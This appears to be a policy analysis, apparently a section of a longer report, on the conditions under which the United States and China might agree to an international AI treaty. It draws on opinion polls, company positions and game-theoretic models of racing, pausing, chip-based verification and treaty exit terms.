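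Polls show strong support for rules on AI, but few include a question about a treaty. The table lists paraphrased questions from four surveys published in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, YouGov (for the campaign group ControlAI), Gallup, and the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG.

| Survey | People asked | Statement they supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | US adults | Nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it | 64% |
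| YouGov for ControlAI | British adults | The law should ban the development of AI smarter than humans | 60% |
| Gallup | US adults | The government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| Melbourne and KPMG | People in 47 countries | AI needs international laws and regulation | 76% |

Only the last question concerns international law, and it doesn't specify what the law would require. The American and British questions are about accepting slower progress or a ban, but they leave out the possibility that China or another rival might go ahead anyway. A question about a treaty that bound both countries and let foreign inspectors into data centres would test support for the kind of agreement that campaigners want. Two of the sponsors also campaign for restrictions. All four surveys predate the incidents of 2026, so they can't show whether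 those incidents changed public opinion.

### What the companies support

Altman told the G7 leaders in June 2026 that countries need an "international forum" to set accepted testing standards, analyse risks impartially and cooperate. In September he and Amodei briefed the Security Council, where they and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre. An institution could provide all of this without a treaty that limits what companies may develop.

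Their calls for a slower pace also differ from support for a treaty. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to the outside evaluators. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, so it has reason to want them to slow down too. But it can pursue that through voluntary coordination or national law, and it can change its mind about either more easily than a state can leave a treaty.

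Some AI companies have moved towards accepting outside oversight. In 2025, Datamation wrote that OpenAI, Meta and Google had consistently resisted third-party scrutiny. It also wrote that staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had endorsed the red lines letter, but that neither Altman nor Amodei had. By November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed a declaration promising outside testing and ways to shut models down, though these promises were only voluntary. Google and Meta had not signed it.

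Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competition. If a rule required every developer to spend $100 million a year on evaluations, the cost would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% for one that earns $500 million. Rules that slow development could also help the leaders, who would probably stay ahead for longer. And if companies help write the tests, they may choose ones that their own models pass.

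The evidence for this suspicion is mixed. Smaller companies such as Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call, which they probably would not have done if they thought it would hinder them in competing with OpenAI. But the declaration sets no limits, so signing it required little of them. The leading companies also take a risk when they describe their products as dangerous, since governments may respond with controls they dislike. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company said the concern behind the order did not justify it. That response could reflect self-interest or honest disagreement with that particular order. The leading companies' support for rules that would restrict them most, such as liability for damage their agents cause or a limit on the largest training runs, would be better evidence of their motives than support for common testing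 standards.

A self-interested company can still be right about the danger and make an agreement easier to reach, as DuPont probably did on ozone. But the leading AI companies have so far asked for less than DuPont, which endorsed an international freeze. They have asked for cooperation but have not persuaded the Trump administration to support international rules.

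## Conditions under which the leading AI states would seek a treaty

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had offered to limit what its companies develop. Several recent papers examine what would have to change for the two governments to want such limits and be able to keep them. Most of the numbers in these papers are assumptions, so the papers are more useful for showing which facts matter than for predicting what governments will do.

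### Pausing or racing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains, could be in each state's self-interest, depending on how bad a loss of control would be. Critics of a moratorium usually assume that it would go against that interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

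In their model, a leader and a follower each choose once between racing and pausing. Four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic size.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states and can be greater than 1.
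- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the result depend less on who is ahead.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a pausing state has no such risk. They base the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes this bad.

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(*B*). Here *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, and *s* is 0.85, the chance that a racing winner keeps control. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, which is 1 − *P* for the leader and *P* for the follower. A state then prefers to pause

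- if its rival pauses, when *C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1;
- if its rival races, when *C* ≥ *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The follower's thresholds are higher than the leader's because it is more likely to lose, so it gains more from speeding up.

In a contest where the winner gets everything (*W* = 1) and both Δ and σ are 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and the leader has a 73% chance of winning if both sides do the same. If the other side pauses, the leader will pause too if *C* is at least 0.39, but the follower will do so only if *C* is at least 2.79. If the other side is racing, the leader will pause only if *C* is above 4.31, and the follower only if it is above 13.42. When *C* is 3.5, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first.

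| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.20 |
| **Leader races** | 0.30, −0.41 | 0.10, −0.30 |

Losing safely is worth 0 in this case, so a *C* of 3.5 means that the gap between catastrophe and losing safely is 3.5 times the gap between losing safely and winning. Each state does better by pausing if the other pauses and by racing if the other races. This is a coordination game, and the states need to trust each other to reach the better outcome.

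With other values, the model has only one stable outcome, in which both states race, both pause, or the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. The table shows the values of *C* that produce each outcome as the gap grows.

| Gap (leader's chance of winning) | Both race | Trust problem | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (50%) | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
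| 0.1 (73%) | Below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 (88%) | Below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

Roussel and colleagues say that racing dominates when the states are nearly equal. By their formulas, however, the trust problem, in which racing is one of two stable outcomes, arises under the widest range of conditions when the states are equal. Each state would then pause if it were confident that the other would too, so diplomacy could achieve the most between near-equals.

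A smaller prize (*W*) or greater uncertainty (σ) also makes pausing easier. With a gap of 0.1, a joint pause becomes stable at a cost of 1.65 instead of 2.79 when *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, and at 1.19 when σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Lowering the assumed risk from 15% to 5% raises this threshold to 4.75.

In this model, a state that "pauses" can still win. A joint pause works like slow, safe development and leaves the leader with a 73% chance of victory. If a treaty instead gave each side a payoff of 0.5, the leader would accept only if *C* were at least 2.06, and the follower only if *C* were at least 0.31. The treaty's terms therefore determine which state is harder to persuade, as they did with the freeze and the equal limits in the earlier example of two rivals.

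*C* depends on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite the open letters of 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the AI safety institutes that followed. Officials did take the subject more seriously, but none of this shows that any government thought the danger outweighed the prize.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that a state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows progress, so a state that pauses alone always loses security, and both states cut safety to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from the assumption, because the calculation leaves out catastrophe. The paper omits it on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while loss of control lies in the future. A government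 that thinks this way will race whatever the value of *C*.

### When a state that expects to win might join

In *Part III* of a series on international security and AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine whether a state that is well ahead would sign an agreement. In their model, the treaty is worth 1 to each state, winning the race is worth *U*, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *D*, and the state would otherwise win with probability *p*, the expected value of racing is *U*(1 − *D*)*p*. The state joins the treaty if this is less than 1.

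They consider it reasonable to assume that *U* is at most 1.5 and *D* at least 10%. With exactly those values, a state joins if its chance of winning is below 74%. They also say that a state with an 80% chance might still join. It would do so only if *U*(1 − *D*) were below 1.25, so it would narrowly refuse at those values, which give 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. The table shows what racing is worth to a state with an 80% chance of winning.

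| Value of winning (*U*) | 10% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk | 33% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.07 |

A value of 1.5 is fairly low. Aarne and Petrie note that it would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size.

The follower can make up the difference with concessions. When *U* is 1.5 and *D* is 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.27 to the follower. If the follower gives up 0.1, for instance by accepting a smaller share of the permitted computing power, the leader gets 1.1 and the follower 0.9, so both prefer the treaty. Such a bargain is possible whenever *U*(1 − *D*) is below 2, provided that the leader gains as much from a concession as the follower loses. The leader also has to believe that the follower will keep its side of the bargain after catching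 up.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, racing would be worth 1.13 to the leader and 0.49 to the follower, so a bargain would still be possible but with less to share.

### Checking compliance through the chips

The treaty Aarne and Petrie envision would use flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed technology in which each advanced AI chip would carry an extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could give other states proof of what the chip had been doing, or block work that the treaty prohibited. This might ease the conflict between inspection and military security, if the device revealed only whether its owner was complying.

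A state would worry about hidden flaws in a processor its rival designed. Each bloc could therefore supply its own processor, and the chip would shut down if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors would also watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one in every thousand devices would give a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. Governments would still have to register or retire the powerful chips that already exist without these processors. Physical protection against tampering is also less established than encryption.

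If the devices only report what chips are doing, a state that leaves the treaty can immediately use all its computing power for prohibited work, and so can its rivals. The resulting race could be faster and more dangerous than the one the treaty interrupted. If the devices block prohibited work, cheating is harder, but a state that finds a way around them gains a larger advantage because its rivals' chips are still restricted.

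*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller proposal, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on AI risk. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train AI, track chips and prohibit research towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

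### Why time works against an agreement

Detecting a violation helps only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for a pause in frontier AI. In that model, a pause can be sustained as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating.

In Gan's main example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each state before monitoring costs, and an open race is worth 1. A state that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't discover the advance in time to respond. If the rival does, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

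If monitors find violations at an average rate of *m* a month and the rival has *w* months to respond, the chance of finding a violation in time is 1 − exp(−*mw*). Deterrence then requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring lowers each side's payoff by 27*m*, and the pause raises it by 1.5 compared with a race, so neither side will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. If *w* is less than 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter a violation lowers each side's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

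The response time shrinks even if both sides comply. At first, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. During the pause neither side's AI becomes more capable, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, so the later a secret programme starts, the faster it progresses.

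| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Supportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The pause remains supportable for 18.9 months, at which point the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. If the treaty also commits both sides to equal safety research, cooperation becomes safer and the pause lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring, without the safety commitment, extends it to 31.8 months. Doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start.

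These dates are illustrations, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without data to estimate them. The cost covers resources but not the danger of revealing secrets to a rival. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68% of secret advances would not be discovered in time. A government that feared a single secret advance by a rival more than it valued the average result would want much stricter checks. Gan's general finding is that a treaty limiting only how states use chips becomes harder to enforce if chips keep accumulating during a pause, and this depends less on the numbers chosen.

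In the model, a leader such as the United States becomes more willing to accept equal limits as its rival catches up, but a smaller lead can also leave too little time for a treaty to work. A follower that was six months behind and had as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for a supportable pause at Gan's original monitoring cost. At half that cost, an agreement could at least begin. Cheaper verification would therefore matter most when both sides were ready to negotiate.

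### How a treaty could end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when states should relax a limit on the computing power used for training. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified how the whole agreement would end once it had served its purpose. The treaties' exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early.

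Finke recommends a fixed five-year period, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

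Governments can agree to a limit on AI before they know what would make it safe enough if they leave the conditions for lifting the limit until later. They might eventually require agreement among scientists that methods for controlling AI work, or require a system to withstand a long attack by paid testers. But conditions that are easy to verify may miss the danger, since accurate measures of it are often hard to verify.

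With a fixed end date, companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend the five years preparing to race. The treaty ends unless the parties agree to continue, so a state that wants to resume development could reject every proposed condition. Renewing the treaty by default would prevent this, but it would make the treaty harder to sign.

The four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on the possibility that a country outside the treaty might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. The notice period is shorter than in most treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outside country could catch up this way, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

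Between the members themselves, four months could be too little warning. A follower might prepare during the notice period and start racing the day it ended, and a secret violator would give no notice. Five years is also much longer than any of the three periods in Gan's example. The comparison is loose, because Finke's limit would still let AI improve through better data and methods, whereas Gan's pause stops all progress.

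### Six conditions

The models and the earlier cases suggest six conditions for a treaty between the leading AI states. The first three determine whether a government wants limits, and the last three determine whether it can get limits it would accept.

| Condition | What one would observe | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments believe that AI could severely harm both countries | Official assessments that treat loss of control as a national danger | Partly met |
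| They think the expected harm outweighs the prize | They hold back their own developers, even at some cost | Not met |
| The leader does not expect its lead to be decisive | It proposes limits that would also bind itself | Not met |
| They can afford to check compliance | Trial inspections, chip registries or jointly designed devices | Not met |
| Other states get acceptable terms | Agreed rules on chip sales and access to AI | Not met |
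| States can relax the limits or leave | Draft terms on duration, notice and review | Untested |

The US and Chinese governments now say they share some risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the new dialogue was meant to guard against them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that nine days later, President Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the two presidents agreed to establish minimum guardrails, but it is unclear what these would require. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* lists cyberattacks on infrastructure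 and the development of biological weapons among both countries' concerns. A government with these concerns may not want to stop development, because it might expect to manage the dangers with better defences at home.

The second condition is strict because a state has to weigh the harm by its likelihood. In the worked case from Roussel and colleagues, the follower would join a pause only once the harm reached nearly three times the prize. In June, the US government kept foreigners from using Anthropic's models, which protected the prize rather than giving it up. Several companies paused training in 2026 after accidents, but on their own initiative.

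Finke puts China's best models about seven months behind the American ones. No one knows whether a lead of that length would be decisive, but the United States is trying to preserve it. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump might let China buy Blackwell chips, made by the American company Nvidia, after newer designs have overtaken them in two or three years, so Washington would be selling to a country it expects to stay behind.

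Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They have also agreed on the incident channel. Both measures depend on what each government chooses to report, and neither would let one side verify how many chips the other has or inspect its data centres. They could still help later, since negotiators would need comparable tests to set capability thresholds.

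The November chip rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. It suggests that Washington could use chip supplies to put pressure on states outside a treaty, much as the ozone treaty's members used trade. But the United States is using this power against China, which has threatened countermeasures. The other countries affected have no say in the rule, and would probably want guaranteed access to chips or models in return for accepting limits. If a treaty has no terms for them, development could move to countries outside it, and Roussel and colleagues expect more competitors to make a pause harder to sustain.

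Exit terms are probably the easiest to agree on, because negotiators can draw on many earlier treaties, but these terms can't make up for the lack of the second and third conditions. Governments can develop verification before they want a treaty, and would need it soon once they want one.

The conditions don't all have to hold equally strongly. A government that was very frightened of losing control of AI might accept limits despite a long lead over its rivals and imperfect verification. Most of the conditions could change quickly after a serious accident, but verification takes time to build.

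### Where the models are weakest

All these models treat each country as a single decision-maker, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president facing an election may choose policies that don't serve the country over the long term. Bessent, who handles much of the dialogue with China, was also frustrated that the Commerce Department was taking so long to restrict certain chips, according to an Associated Press report relayed by HeadTopics. The same American officials can therefore favour both cooperation on accidents and a tougher technological race. A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, unless the president found another legal route.

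The models also assume that both sides agree on the odds of winning. In Aarne and Petrie's example, two evenly matched states each value racing at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675, and both join a treaty. If each instead believes it has an 80% chance of winning, both value racing at 1.08 and refuse. Concessions can't solve this, because each thinks the other should make them. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly disagreed about how long the American lead would last.

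Some governments may doubt that a catastrophe is possible. Suppose the follower in Roussel and colleagues' worked case puts the risk at 1% instead of 15%, but still expects the same speed advantage from racing. It will then join a pause only if it considers catastrophe about 56 times as bad as victory is good. People who think AI could kill everyone may readily accept that ratio, but a government that thinks the worst outcome is a costly accident will not.

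States that doubt AI will cause a catastrophe can still want a treaty. If both sides in Aarne and Petrie's model put the risk of catastrophe at zero, racing is worth 0.75 to each of two equal rivals, which is less than the treaty is worth. As in ordinary arms control, the treaty would let them avoid a gamble on national defeat. They prefer it only if winning is worth less than twice as much as the existing balance and neither thinks it is far ahead.

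A greater risk doesn't always help either. Gan also ran the model with the risks of its underlying scenario, in which a race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume the race after discovering a violation, so its threat to resume doesn't deter violations. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement is supportable only from then until month 10.4. When Gan lowered the scenario's risk for a single country developing at full speed from 75% to 25%, cooperation was worth so little that the pause was supportable for only 0.1 months. An agreement enforced by this threat therefore needs a risk high enough to make cooperation worthwhile but low enough that the leader would still resume the race after a violation.

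### The case against a treaty

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues quote this as an objection to the United States stopping alone. It is persuasive on that point, but less persuasive against a treaty that also bound China, unless China could cheat without the United States noticing in time.

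Even if every state complied, a treaty would delay advances in medicine, science and productivity. Suppose a five-year limit deprived a country of benefits worth 0.25, and a catastrophe would be a loss of 10. If the treaty removed the whole risk of catastrophe, it would be worthwhile only when that risk was above 2.5%. A government that accepted the model's figure of 15% would sign, while one that put the risk at 1% would be right, by its own estimate, to refuse. Much of the dispute over whether a treaty is desirable is therefore about the size of the risk, which negotiators can't settle.

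Others may accept the danger but think a treaty premature. Finke expects that American and Chinese experts surveyed today would give many contradictory answers about which risks matter and how to address them. Computing power is convenient to limit because states can count chips, but it measures danger poorly and becomes less useful as methods improve. A treaty based on the wrong measure might be hard to correct once an institution and an industry had grown up around it. This is a good argument against detailed permanent limits, but a much weaker one against developing verification or agreeing on tests, which would be useful whichever limits states eventually chose.

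A badly designed agreement could also increase the danger. If it broke down after states had spent years accumulating chips, they might race with far more computing power than they had before the agreement. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a global catastrophe rises from 80% to 97% when the leader alone caps its monthly risk and the follower races at full speed. The cap slows the leader just as AI becomes most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up. A treaty that one side kept and the other secretly broke might have a similar effect.

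An institution that could switch off the world's AI chips would have enormous power. Aarne and Petrie warn that if the chips could run only with a certain state's approval, that state could withhold it to extract concessions from the others. They suggest letting chips fall back on a basic set of permitted uses if governments fail to agree, though this would be technically difficult at first. A treaty that relied on inspections would create less of this power, but if it collapsed, more of the chips would be available for a race.
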